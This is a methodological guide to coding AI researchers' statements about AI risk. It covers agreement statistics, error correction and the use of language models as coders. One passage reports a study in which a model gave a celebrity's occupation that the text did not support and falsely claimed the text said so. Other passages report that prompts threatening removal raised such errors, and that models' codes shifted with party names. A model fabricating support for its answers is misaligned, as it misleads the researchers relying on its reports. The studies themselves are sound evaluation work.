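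Coders also need to account for conditions attached to a probability. If a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at "20% if we build superintelligence" and gives superintelligence a 50% chance of being built by 2060, the chance that it is built by then and leads to catastrophe is 10%, not 20%. If the researcher gives no probability for superintelligence, a coder shouldn't substitute someone else's.

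### Matching definitions

A probability is hard to interpret unless it is clear which event it describes. Aird notes that in a 2014 interview Stuart Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then lowered this to 50% for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and said 60% for AI in general. Aird couldn't tell whether Armstrong meant extinction alone or existential catastrophe more broadly.

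Definitions of AGI vary even more. Among the predictions that jessicata collected, the programmer Victor Taelin defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. David Patterson defined it as AI that can do all jobs. For Demis Hassabis, a benchmark was whether AI could come up with something like relativity from what Einstein knew. Each number in the dataset should therefore have these details beside it, in the speaker's words where possible:

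- the level of AI or the kind of catastrophe
- the probability, and whether it is exact, a minimum or a maximum
- the period it covers and the date of the statement
- any condition

If two definitions match in substance, the team can pool the numbers. If one event can't happen without the other, a number for one sets a limit on the other. Armstrong and Sotala used dates for partial AI and superintelligent AI as if they were dates for human-level AI, because the list had few of each, in roughly equal numbers. It would be more accurate to treat "superintelligence by 2040" as human-level AI by 2040, and "partial AI in about 2040" as human-level AI after 2040. A 10% chance of extinction means at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under the codebook's broader definition.

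But people don't always follow this logic. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues put full automation of occupations almost seventy years later than full automation of tasks. Limits that rely on comparing two definitions are therefore less trustworthy than limits from a single definition.

Whether to combine those two survey questions is disputed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* favours combining them, with moderate confidence. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives a combined date of 2073, while the separate answers are 2047 and 2116. Combining makes some sense if the questions ask about the same thing in different words, and a survey can assign the wordings at random. But writers choose their own definitions, and those who expect AI soon may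 prefer definitions that are easier to meet. A combined date would then depend partly on how many writers used each definition.

It is reasonable to keep two definitions separate if switching between them changes the typical date by more than the spread of dates under either one. A team should also keep them separate if either event could happen without the other, as with Patterson's definition, which involves jobs, and Hassabis's, which involves relativity. The team can group statements that don't define "AGI" separately and report its results with and without them.

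## Measuring whether coders agree

A codebook works if two people who apply it separately to the same statement usually choose the same code. Benoit (2011) calls this *reproducibility* in *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis. A team can also test *stability*, by having one coder code the same texts twice, or *accuracy*, by comparing a coder's answers with codes the team takes to be correct. Stability is weak evidence because a coder can repeat the same mistake. Accuracy is the strongest evidence, but someone first has to establish the correct codes. Most studies test reproducibility, often starting by counting how often the coders agree.

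That count can be misleading. In an invented example, two coders mark 100 statements as concerned or unconcerned about AI risk. Both mark 85 statements as unconcerned and five as concerned. They disagree on the other ten, with each coder marking five of them as concerned. They therefore agree on 90% of the statements. But a second coder who marked every statement as unconcerned without reading any would also have agreed with the first on 90%, because the first coder marked 90 statements as unconcerned.

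### Kappa and alpha

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960, now called *Cohen's kappa*, that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of "concerned" codes at random. Each coder in the example marks 10% of the statements as concerned. By chance, both would choose "concerned" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of statements and "unconcerned" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so p_e is 0.82 and

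κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The coders achieved 44% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The coder who read nothing would get a kappa of zero.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, which is 0.10 in the example. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates it after pooling all the coders' codes. The pool here has 200 codes, 20 of them "concerned". The probability that two codes drawn from it differ is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 ≈ 0.45.

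If the coders had instead agreed on 45 concerned and 45 unconcerned statements and split on the same ten, raw agreement would still be 90%. But the agreement expected by chance would be only 50%, so both kappa and alpha would be 0.80.

The same thing happens with real texts. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students recoded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed about 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues and 88% of the time on whether it concerned fiscal policy. Alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy but 0.37 for commercial issues, because few of the texts coded for commercial issues were about them.

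Kappa and alpha usually come out close together, as they do here. They differ more when one coder uses a category more often than the other. If the first coder had marked all ten disputed statements as concerned and the second had marked none of them, their totals would have been 15 and five. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.46, even though the coders would differ consistently in how they applied the rule. Alpha would stay at 0.45, which is a small point in its favour.

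### Ordered scales, gaps and extra coders

Either measure works when two coders each code every statement into unordered categories. In other cases, alpha is usually more convenient. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends alpha as the standard measure and provides free software for calculating it.

On an ordered scale, some disagreements are worse than others. The policy question in the codebook runs from "stop" through "restrict" to "continue", and a coder who confuses the two ends has made a bigger mistake than one who confuses neighbours. Alpha can weight each disagreement by its size. Suppose two coders agree on 20 "stop", 30 "restrict" and 30 "continue" statements and disagree on 20 more:

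| The 20 disagreements (invented) | Alpha, ignoring order | Alpha, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "stop" or "restrict", 10 "restrict" or "continue" | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 20 "stop" or "continue" | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The last column treats the three answers as equally spaced, so a disagreement between the two ends counts four times as much as one between neighbours. If that spacing seems arbitrary, another version of alpha uses only the order of the answers. *Weighted kappa* also gives partial credit when coders choose neighbouring answers.

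"No position" and "mixed" don't fall on this scale, so a team should first calculate alpha for all the answers, treating them as unordered categories, and then calculate the ordered version for only the statements that both coders placed on the scale. When alpha uses squared distances between dates, a single disagreement over a prediction for the year 3000 can outweigh all the others. Grouping dates into periods or using only their order avoids this.

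A coder may leave a statement uncoded, for instance because it is in Japanese and they can't read it. Cohen's kappa can't use that statement, but Krippendorff's alpha uses every statement that at least two people have coded. Alpha is therefore useful when three or four coders share the work and each reads only part of it.

Kappa has versions for three or more coders, but their names are confusing. In a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio complain about inconsistent terminology in the literature and point out that one statistic often reported as "kappa" actually extends a different measure, Scott's pi. A team that reports kappa for more than two coders should name the exact version and the software it used.

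### Rare categories

Many researchers think kappa and alpha give unfairly low scores when some categories are rare. In the first example above, the coders disagreed on only ten statements out of 100, yet got a score that most reviewers would reject. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet blames the way kappa calculates chance agreement, which can approach 100% when almost every text falls into one category. He argues that with two categories, chance agreement should never exceed 50%.

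Gwet's alternative, *AC1*, has the same form as kappa but a different p_e. For two categories it is

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of statements that the coders put in one of them. In the first example this gives 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18 instead of 0.82, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82 ≈ 0.88. (The 18% that Gwet counts as chance agreement is almost exactly what Krippendorff counts as chance disagreement.)

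The choice of agreement statistic can matter a lot. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* looked at pairs of clinicians who diagnosed personality disorders. One pair's agreement on schizoid personality disorder was 0.57 by kappa and 0.76 by AC1. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 social media posts, used AC1 as its main measure because several of its codes were rare.

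One reply is that the coders deserve the low score. In the first example, each coder called ten statements concerned, and the other coder agreed about only five. This should worry anyone who wants to know who is concerned, however well the coders agree about everybody else. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models agreed on 97% of the texts they had both coded, with a kappa of 0.60. The study attributes the low kappa to the rarity of the category, which covered about 5% of texts. But if the models disagreed on 3% of texts and the category covered only 5%, then roughly a third of the codes for it were in dispute.

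AC1 also does badly with the coder who read nothing:

| 100 invented statements | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unconcerned | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Evenly divided | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second coder reads nothing | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The pair that includes the coder who read nothing has the highest AC1 in the table. This is a serious objection to using AC1 alone in a study of AI researchers, where some positions will be rare and tired coders may default to the most common answer.

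The dispute is partly about what a reliability coefficient should measure. For Krippendorff, it should show how far researchers can trust the data to represent something worth analysing. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to him, argues that it should describe "coders' ability to give consistent results". On that view, two coders who both recognise 85 unconcerned statements deserve credit for it. But a team estimating the share of concerned researchers needs data it can trust, so alpha is the better main measure.

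The team should also publish the full table of each coder's choices, so readers can calculate any measure of agreement they prefer. If a code is so rare that alpha is very uncertain, the team can run a second test on texts with more examples of it and report that result separately.

### Thresholds and confidence intervals

Krippendorff's customary thresholds are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. They are useful conventions, but reliability doesn't change sharply at 0.80. Coders can reach 0.80 while disagreeing on 10% of statements if half are coded as concerned, but on only about 3.6% if a tenth are.

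On the other popular scale, by Landis and Koch, kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that researchers cannot apply the same labels to AC1. If they did, the first example would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

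According to *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability, and What to Do About It* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015), researchers typically improve their coding until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disagreements in arbitrary ways, and then ignore those disagreements. The paper shows that this can severely bias the results. How much error is acceptable depends on the conclusion. Coding with an alpha of 0.70 may be reliable enough to show that 70% of one group and 20% of another are concerned, but not that concern rose from 40% to 43% in a year.

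An alpha from 100 statements is also only an estimate. The usual way to find its uncertainty is the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 100 statements at random from the 100 that both coders coded, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate alpha for this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results and leave out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

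For the mostly unconcerned statements, the interval for alpha runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, because only 15 of the 100 statements received a "concerned" code from any coder. For the evenly divided statements, it runs from about 0.7 to 0.9. A team that gets an alpha of 0.45 on the mostly unconcerned set can therefore conclude little except that it needs more concerned statements.

If the test includes several statements by the same person, the bootstrap should draw people instead of statements, since somebody who writes ambiguously once will probably do so again. Li and Fang similarly drew whole manifestos when they tested language models on them. Free software can do most of these calculations. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) describes a tool for people who don't want to program.

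### What happened when coders recoded party manifestos

In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) tested how well coders agreed in the Manifesto Project, where almost every text had been coded once, by one person. They asked coders the project had trained to code two sample texts online, one from Britain and one from New Zealand, then compared the answers with the project's own "gold standard" codes.

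| Test text | Coders | Quasi-sentences | Median kappa | Mean exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 17 | 107 | 0.43 | 47% |
| New Zealand | 12 | 72 | 0.54 | 60% |

Li and Fang recalculated the agreement percentages from the original data. Both percentages compare coders with the project's gold standard, not with each other. On the British text, the average trained coder chose a different category from the gold standard for more than half the quasi-sentences.

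The real error was probably larger in one respect, because the test texts were already divided into quasi-sentences. Benoit reports that when coders had to divide a text themselves, the number of quasi-sentences they found had a standard deviation of 19.

The project's own published reliability figure was a correlation between the percentages that a coder and the gold standard gave to each category. This correlation can be high even if the coder gets many sentences wrong. For example, if a coder mislabels ten welfare sentences as equality and ten equality sentences as welfare, the percentages stay the same.

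The mistakes carried over into the left-right score. In one test that Benoit describes, the gold standard put the text at 25.2, on the right of a scale from −100 to 100, while the median score from the test coders was 5.96. Random mistakes tend to pull the score towards the centre, because a right-wing text has more right-wing sentences to miscode than left-wing ones. For the same reason, careless coding of a strongly worded essay about AI will usually make its writer look more moderate.

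Mikhaylov and his co-authors concluded that misclassification was a "serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its categories. More recent data suggests that the problem persists. In manifestos from 2018 to 2025, Li and Fang found 590 cases where a quasi-sentence was repeated word for word in the same manifesto. In 161 of them, the copies had different codes. The sentences around a copy can justify a different code, so not all of these are mistakes.

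The manifesto researchers McDonald and Budge defend their data in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*. They argue that the estimates have proved robust and valid in a wide variety of research, and that earlier assessments of random error were wrong in opposite directions, one overstating reliability and the other understating it. Both sides may be partly right, because errors in single sentences can partly cancel out across a long manifesto, or across the many manifestos in a large study, but they distort a score for one short text much more. AI researchers often write only one short text on the subject, so a study of them can't count on errors cancelling out in each person's score.

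### Correcting a share for coding errors

Agreement measures don't show which way coding errors push a result. To find out, a team needs to estimate two other rates by comparing its coders' work with reference codes, which are careful human codes for a random subset of the texts. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly concerned statements that coders mark as concerned, and *specificity* is the share of truly unconcerned statements that they mark as unconcerned.

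Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 85%, and 200 of 1,000 statements truly express concern. Coders correctly mark 180 of those 200 as concerned and wrongly mark 120 (15%) of the other 800. They report that 30% of statements express concern, when the true share is 20%. Even with these fairly high rates, 40% of the "concerned" codes are wrong, because statements without concern outnumber those with it four to one.

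In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for medical screening that reverses the calculation:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

In the invented study of 1,000 researchers, coders judged 120 of the 200 people with codable statements, or 60%, to be concerned. If the same error rates applied to those people, the formula would leave that share unchanged. Coders would miss 12 of the 120 people who were truly concerned and wrongly count 12 of the other 80 as concerned. These errors would happen to cancel out, so the overall share would be right even though 24 people had the wrong code.

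Coders' mistakes can still bias comparisons between groups. If 20% of academics and 60% of laboratory staff were truly concerned, coders would report 30% and 60%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 30. *Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression. Can We Fix It?* tests ways to use validation data to correct more complicated comparisons. It deals with automatic classifiers, but human mistakes bias comparisons in the same way.

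The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If a team estimates specificity from 80 unconcerned statements and gets 85%, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 93%. With sensitivity still at 90%, those limits correct the apparent 30% to between 10% and 28%. A team should publish this range along with the corrected figure. It should also check whether the error rates differ between groups, since coders may, for example, misread dry academic prose more often than blunt posts.

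Rogan and Gladen's formula also assumes that every statement has a correct code, which is doubtful for some texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests identifying the texts that a reasonable person could code either way, then calculating the result twice, once with all of them in one category and once with all of them in the other. If the ten disputed statements in the first example are ambiguous, between 5% and 15% of the statements express concern, whereas each coder would have reported 10% without a range.

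### A routine for two coders

Piloting the codebook can also train both coders, who should discuss every disagreement so the team can clarify the rules. Clearer rules can raise agreement a lot. When *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave one vague codebook clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though having seen the same texts once before may have helped them a little. The coders should then take a test on new texts and start the main coding only if the results are good enough for the study's purpose.

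In the main coding, two people should code every statement without seeing each other's answers. Large projects often save money by double coding only a sample, but this one is small enough to double code in full. If the 200 researchers have three statements each and a statement takes ten minutes to code, the two coders will need 200 hours in total, much less than the search for the texts takes.

Before coding starts, someone other than the coders should remove the author's name, employer and account name from each text. A coder who knows that Yann LeCun is a sceptic may read an ambiguous sentence of his as sceptical, and two coders with the same expectation will agree on it. Their shared prejudice would then raise alpha. Removing names won't always hide who wrote a text, since it may mention the writer's own papers or have a recognisable style. Coders should note when they think they recognise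 a writer, so that the team can check whether they code those texts differently.

A third person then settles the disagreements, without knowing which coder gave which answer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), a study of online job listings, is a good model. Two new coders piloted the codebook, which uncovered missing definitions, and then independently coded all 981 listings. On a six-point score they agreed exactly 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.90. The third person reviewed 873 listings, including every disagreement and every case a coder had flagged as ambiguous, and sided with one coder 55% of the time and the other 45%. A much more uneven split would have suggested that one coder had misunderstood the rules.

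Alpha must be calculated from the codes assigned before anyone settled the disagreements. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push them, reports that alpha among the human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after one person ruled on the disputes, and acknowledges that the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person was.

If a ruling changes the codebook, the coders should return to the earlier texts that the new rule affects. They should also recode about 50 early texts at the end to see whether their standards have drifted.

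Finally, the team should publish both coders' original answers and the final codes, subject to the privacy rules for named people. It should report alpha with an interval for each of the four questions, because an average could hide a question on which the coders hardly agreed. It should also report alpha for the final code given to each person, because two coders who disagree about a single statement may also disagree about the person if that statement is the latest one.

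## Using language models as coders

Two people need about 200 hours in total to code 600 statements, so a small study can manage without a language model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that coding by hand can be cheaper and more efficient for smaller projects, because writing and testing prompts also takes time. Models are more useful for a study with thousands of texts, or for a team that wants to recode everything after changing a definition. But they make some mistakes that careful human coders would not. Famous authors are a particular problem, because a model may have learned their views from other sources and may rely on those when coding the text.

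### A procedure for model coding

The codebook that human coders use can also serve as the model's instructions. A sensible procedure is:

1. Put the whole codebook in the prompt, including the borderline cases. Send one statement at a time in a new session, so that one answer can't influence the next.
2. Require the model to copy supporting passages, as human coders do. A simple program can then check that each passage really appears in the text.
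3. Code each statement several times, both with the same prompt and with a few reworded versions. Use the most common answer, and have a person look at statements whose codes keep changing.
4. Have people produce the reference codes without seeing the model's answers.
5. Save the prompts, the settings, the exact version of the model and every answer it gave.

The team should finish writing the prompt before it looks at the reference codes. If it adjusts the prompt until the model's codes match them, the model will agree with human coders more on those texts than on the rest. Saving the model version matters because companies can change the models they host without telling anyone, as *A Methodological Guide* warns, and older versions can be hard to recover. A team can avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model.

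Agreement between repeated runs of a model shows that its coding is stable, but it is no stronger evidence that the coding is correct than a person's agreement with their own earlier coding. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models code statements about immigration ten times each. Krippendorff's alpha was mostly above 0.8 between runs of the same model, but only 0.43 to 0.56 between the models and human coders.

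### Asking for a position and averaging the answers

Political scientists have also used models to place texts on a scale. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models tweets by members of the US Congress, one at a time, and asked where each stood between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right). The models could answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content. To place a senator, the researchers averaged the scores of 100 of the senator's tweets, chosen at random. For a party manifesto, they had the models score each sentence separately, then averaged the sentences that received a number.

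They compared the results with four benchmarks:

| Texts | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| 899 tweets from Congress | Ratings by about 20 members of the public per tweet |
| Tweets by 98 senators | The senators' votes |
| 18 British manifestos | Sentence-by-sentence coding by political scientists |
| 36 speeches to the European Parliament, in 10 languages | Crowd workers' coding of translations |

The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with these benchmarks. The models can't have memorised the answers for the first set, because politicians posted those tweets after GPT-4's training data ended. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

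A high correlation shows that a model puts texts in roughly the right order, but the scores can still be wrong. If a model scored every text ten points too high, the correlation would stay the same, but more texts would pass a fixed threshold for "concerned". A single scale would also merge the codebook's four questions, so it is better to have the model answer each separately. Le Mens and Gallego advise against using their method in a new field without checking it there first.

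Their method uses what people wrote. They contrast it with an earlier study that gave models pairs of politicians' names and asked which was, for instance, more in favour of gun control. The equivalent here would be to ask a model what Geoffrey Hinton thinks about extinction. It would probably give a reasonable summary of his reputation, but without a dated passage that anyone could check. It would have almost no information about a doctoral student with two posts.

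### How often model coding leads to a wrong conclusion

A study that compares groups can reach a wrong result even when its model codes most texts correctly. The 2025 study *Large Language Model Hacking* tested this on 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets. Several tasks used party manifestos, and others used tweets, news articles and survey answers. The study used 18 models and five to seven differently worded prompts for each task, which produced 13 million codes in total.

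The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. It tested each hypothesis with human codes and with each model's codes, and checked whether the two results agreed on statistical significance. The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% with the smallest, compared with the 53% that random codes would have given.

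GPT-4o, the best of the 18, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human codes showed none. Where the human codes did show a difference, it missed 32% and reversed the direction of another 4%. (The overall rate gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference.)

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also found that models with similar headline performance can lead to different scientific conclusions. A team studying AI researchers should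 therefore choose its model and prompts in advance and publish the results from all the combinations it tried.

These error rates may overstate the problem. A result counts as wrong if it moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it, even if the estimated difference hardly changes, and errors were most common near that threshold. All 18 models are also more than a year old. But increasing model size helped less and less, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the error rate of Llama models only from 37% to 32%. Error rates also did not depend on how well human coders agreed on a task, so a high alpha between two people is no evidence that a model can replace them.

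The study tested 21 remedies that use some human codes. Adding these to the model's codes did little, and false differences still appeared in 30–38% of cases. Using 100 human codes and ignoring the model reduced this to about 10%. Statistical corrections that combine the two sets of codes also reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Picking the model that did best on the human-coded texts reduced the overall error rate by only about four points. Using 1,000 human codes without any model did best overall, with wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

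This is a strong argument for coding everything by hand in a study of a few hundred AI researchers. A larger study can still gain from using a model if it corrects the model's results. The corrected analysis misses more differences, mostly because it accounts for how uncertain the results are.

### When the human coders are wrong

All these comparisons treat human codes as correct. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested that assumption on 2,560 messages that teachers sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five models coded the messages, and could give each message several codes from a list of 72. The study measured agreement between two coders on a message as the number of codes both gave it, divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people but 0.30 between a person and a model. Most researchers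 would conclude from this that the models coded worse.

An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of answers without knowing where they came from. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a preference, they preferred the person's answer 265 times and the model's 250 times. The results varied by model. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's answer in 59% of its comparisons with people, but Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 37%.

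For some codes, the human coders seem to have shared a mistake. They agreed fairly well on which messages were about developing skills in English language arts. But when only the humans or only the models had used that code, the expert supported 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the humans'. The models did worse than the humans on codes that depended on a teacher's unstated purpose. For "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to pupils' different levels), the expert supported 86% of the humans' uses and 27% of the models'.

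The study used one expert and one codebook, so it can't show that the models were right, and Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. It does show that agreement with human coders is an incomplete test of a model's accuracy. Two people coding AI texts could both miss a clear statement of concern because it appears in a dry technical paper, and a model that coded it correctly would then appear to be wrong.

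A study of AI researchers can easily include a similar check. The third person who settles disagreements can see the model's answer alongside the human ones, in random order and without labels. That person should also review some statements on which everyone agreed, since people and models can make the same mistake.

### Famous names

A model's training data probably includes a great deal by and about Yoshua Bengio. If the model codes a short post of his about neural networks, it might enter "serious" for the likelihood of catastrophe because the training data describes him as worried, even though the post doesn't mention the subject. That code would be wrong for the post, although it describes Bengio accurately. Coding this way would also hide any change in his views, because the model would give his old posts the position he is known for now.

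Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether models fill in facts about a person from their training instead of relying on the text. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person either an invented name or the name of one of 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia. They then asked three current models to report facts such as the person's occupation using only the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the famous person, all three models followed the text. When the text didn't mention an occupation, two of the models correctly answered that they couldn't tell. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the famous person's occupation 17% of the time, but never did so when the name was invented.

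One text described Sheryl Crow as someone who likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment, with the false explanation that the text identified her as an entertainer. Requiring an exact supporting passage would probably catch many errors like this. Almost 99% of the unsupported answers were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would catch few of them.

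Some prompt wording made the problem worse. The rate for occupation rose from 17% to 29% when Wang and Song promised a bonus for each specific answer, and to 26% when they warned that the project would remove inaccurate coders. A prompt for coding AI researchers should therefore never suggest that "no position" is a failure. Adding a sentence that said the person was not the celebrity eliminated the problem, as did hiding the name. That sentence would be false for texts Bengio wrote, so hiding his name is the better choice.

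The study dealt with facts, and opinions may be harder to code because the text is often ambiguous. Vallejo Vera and Driggers took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos and attached different party names to the same words. Their models were more likely to code a statement as positive if it was attributed to the Greens or the Social Democrats, and as negative if it was attributed to the conservative People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Human coders had been swayed in this way only by the Green and Freedom Party labels. In comparable calculations, the Green label raised the chance of a positive code by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for people. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

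The same design works for researchers. A team can take 50 statements and have the model code each one four times: with the real author's name, with no name, with an invented name, and with the name of a famous researcher known for the opposite view. In an invented example, the model codes 20 of the statements as "serious" with Geoffrey Hinton's name and 12 with Yann LeCun's. Since the statements are identical, the names must cause the difference. The test should include some texts unrelated to AI risk, because Wang and Song found errors only where the text didn't address the question being coded.

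If hiding names changes the codes, the team should hide them in the whole study. Replacing every name with the same placeholder can make a text unreadable, since "Hinton thinks LeCun is wrong" becomes "person thinks person is wrong". *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes an alternative that gives each person their own placeholder and uses it throughout the text.

Removing the author's name from a text doesn't always prevent a model from recognizing the author. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) removed the names of three Spanish party leaders from their posts, but a post that speaks for the government could only be by the prime minister. After the model has coded a text, researchers can use a separate prompt to ask it who the author is. If its codes differ from the reference codes more often for texts whose authors it guesses correctly than for other texts, people should code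 the texts whose authors it recognizes.

### Could a model's own estimate affect its codes?

Models also produce their own answers when asked about extinction. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models a question from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The table compares the models' answers with those of the researchers who answered the same question.

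| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and how companies trained the models. Kauk did not ask the models to code any texts, so the study doesn't show whether these estimates affect coding, but they might. If a team asks a model to turn a researcher's phrase "a real risk" into a number, the model may well choose something close to 10%. If it did this for hundreds of people, researchers would seem to agree far more than they do. The p(doom) figures that a model supplied for Brooks and Dupuis's leaderboard could have this flaw. This is another reason to leave such phrases as categories rather than convert them to numbers.

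The effect on categories such as "serious" and "remote" would be harder to see. The team could look for it by taking the statements that human coders marked "no position" and counting the model's mistakes in each direction. If the model wrongly codes 30 of them as "serious" and five as "remote", its coding is biased towards concern. The cause could be the model's own estimate or something else, such as a tendency to read "could" as "probably will", but the team needs to correct for the bias either way.

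Another test is to have models with high and low estimates code the same ambiguous statements. This test might miss a real effect because most models give similar estimates. For the same reason, a majority vote among several models may not remove the bias.

### Correcting the result with reference codes

A team can correct a model's overall result without knowing why it makes mistakes. Suppose a model codes 2,000 texts and marks 40% of them as concerned. People code 200 of the texts, chosen at random, and mark 34% as concerned. On the same 200 texts, the model's figure is 42%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

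For text i, let M_i be the model's code and H_i the code that people would give it, with 1 for concerned and 0 for unconcerned. Then

H_i = M_i + (H_i − M_i)

This is true of every text, so it is also true of the averages. The share that people would have found in all 2,000 texts is the model's share plus the average difference between people and the model. The team knows the model's share for all the texts and can estimate the average difference from the 200:

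0.40 + (0.34 − 0.42) = 0.32

The corrected estimate is 32%. It is lower than the 34% that people found in the 200 texts because, judging by the model's figures, that subset happened to have a slightly higher share of concerned texts than the full set.

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method published in Science in 2023. To work out the uncertainty, the team also needs to know how often people and the model disagreed:

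| 200 texts | Model: concerned | Model: unconcerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: concerned | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| People: unconcerned | 22 | 110 | 132 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

They disagreed on 28 texts, or 14%. The standard error of the average difference is

√((0.14 − 0.08²) / 200) ≈ 0.026

Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from this difference, since the model's 40% rests on ten times as many texts. The results of the three possible approaches are:

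| Approach | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 2,000 codes, uncorrected | 40% | 38% to 42% |
| People's 200 codes only | 34% | 27% to 41% |
| Both, corrected | 32% | 27% to 37% |

The uncorrected result looks the most precise but is probably wrong. The corrected result is about as precise as coding 300 texts by hand without a model, so using the model has saved the team from coding roughly another 100 texts, a modest gain. If people and the model disagreed on more than about 23% of the texts, with the same eight-point gap, the team would get a more precise answer by ignoring the model.

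Rogan and Gladen's formula, which uses sensitivity and specificity, would give almost the same estimate here, 31%, but prediction-powered inference is easier to extend to averages and to comparisons between groups.

*Design-based supervised learning* uses the same idea but lets a team choose some texts for human coding more often than others. It replaces each code with

M_i + (R_i / π_i) × (H_i − M_i)

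where R_i is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they did not, and π_i is the probability that the team would choose it. In the example, π_i is 0.1 for every text, so each difference between people and the model counts ten times. The model marked 800 of the 2,000 texts as concerned. Among the 200, it marked 16 more than people did, which counts as 160. That leaves 640, or 32%, as before.

A team might have people code half of the texts by famous researchers and a twentieth of the rest. Each difference between the human and model codes would then count twice in the first group and 20 times in the second. According to *Large Language Model Hacking*, the method works however biased the model is, as long as the team knows each text's chance of being chosen for human coding and none of these chances is zero. Coding the 200 shortest texts, or the first 200 that the searchers found, would break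 this rule. A related method, *confidence-driven inference*, directs human coders to texts the model is likely to get wrong and gives the model's codes less weight if they are inaccurate.

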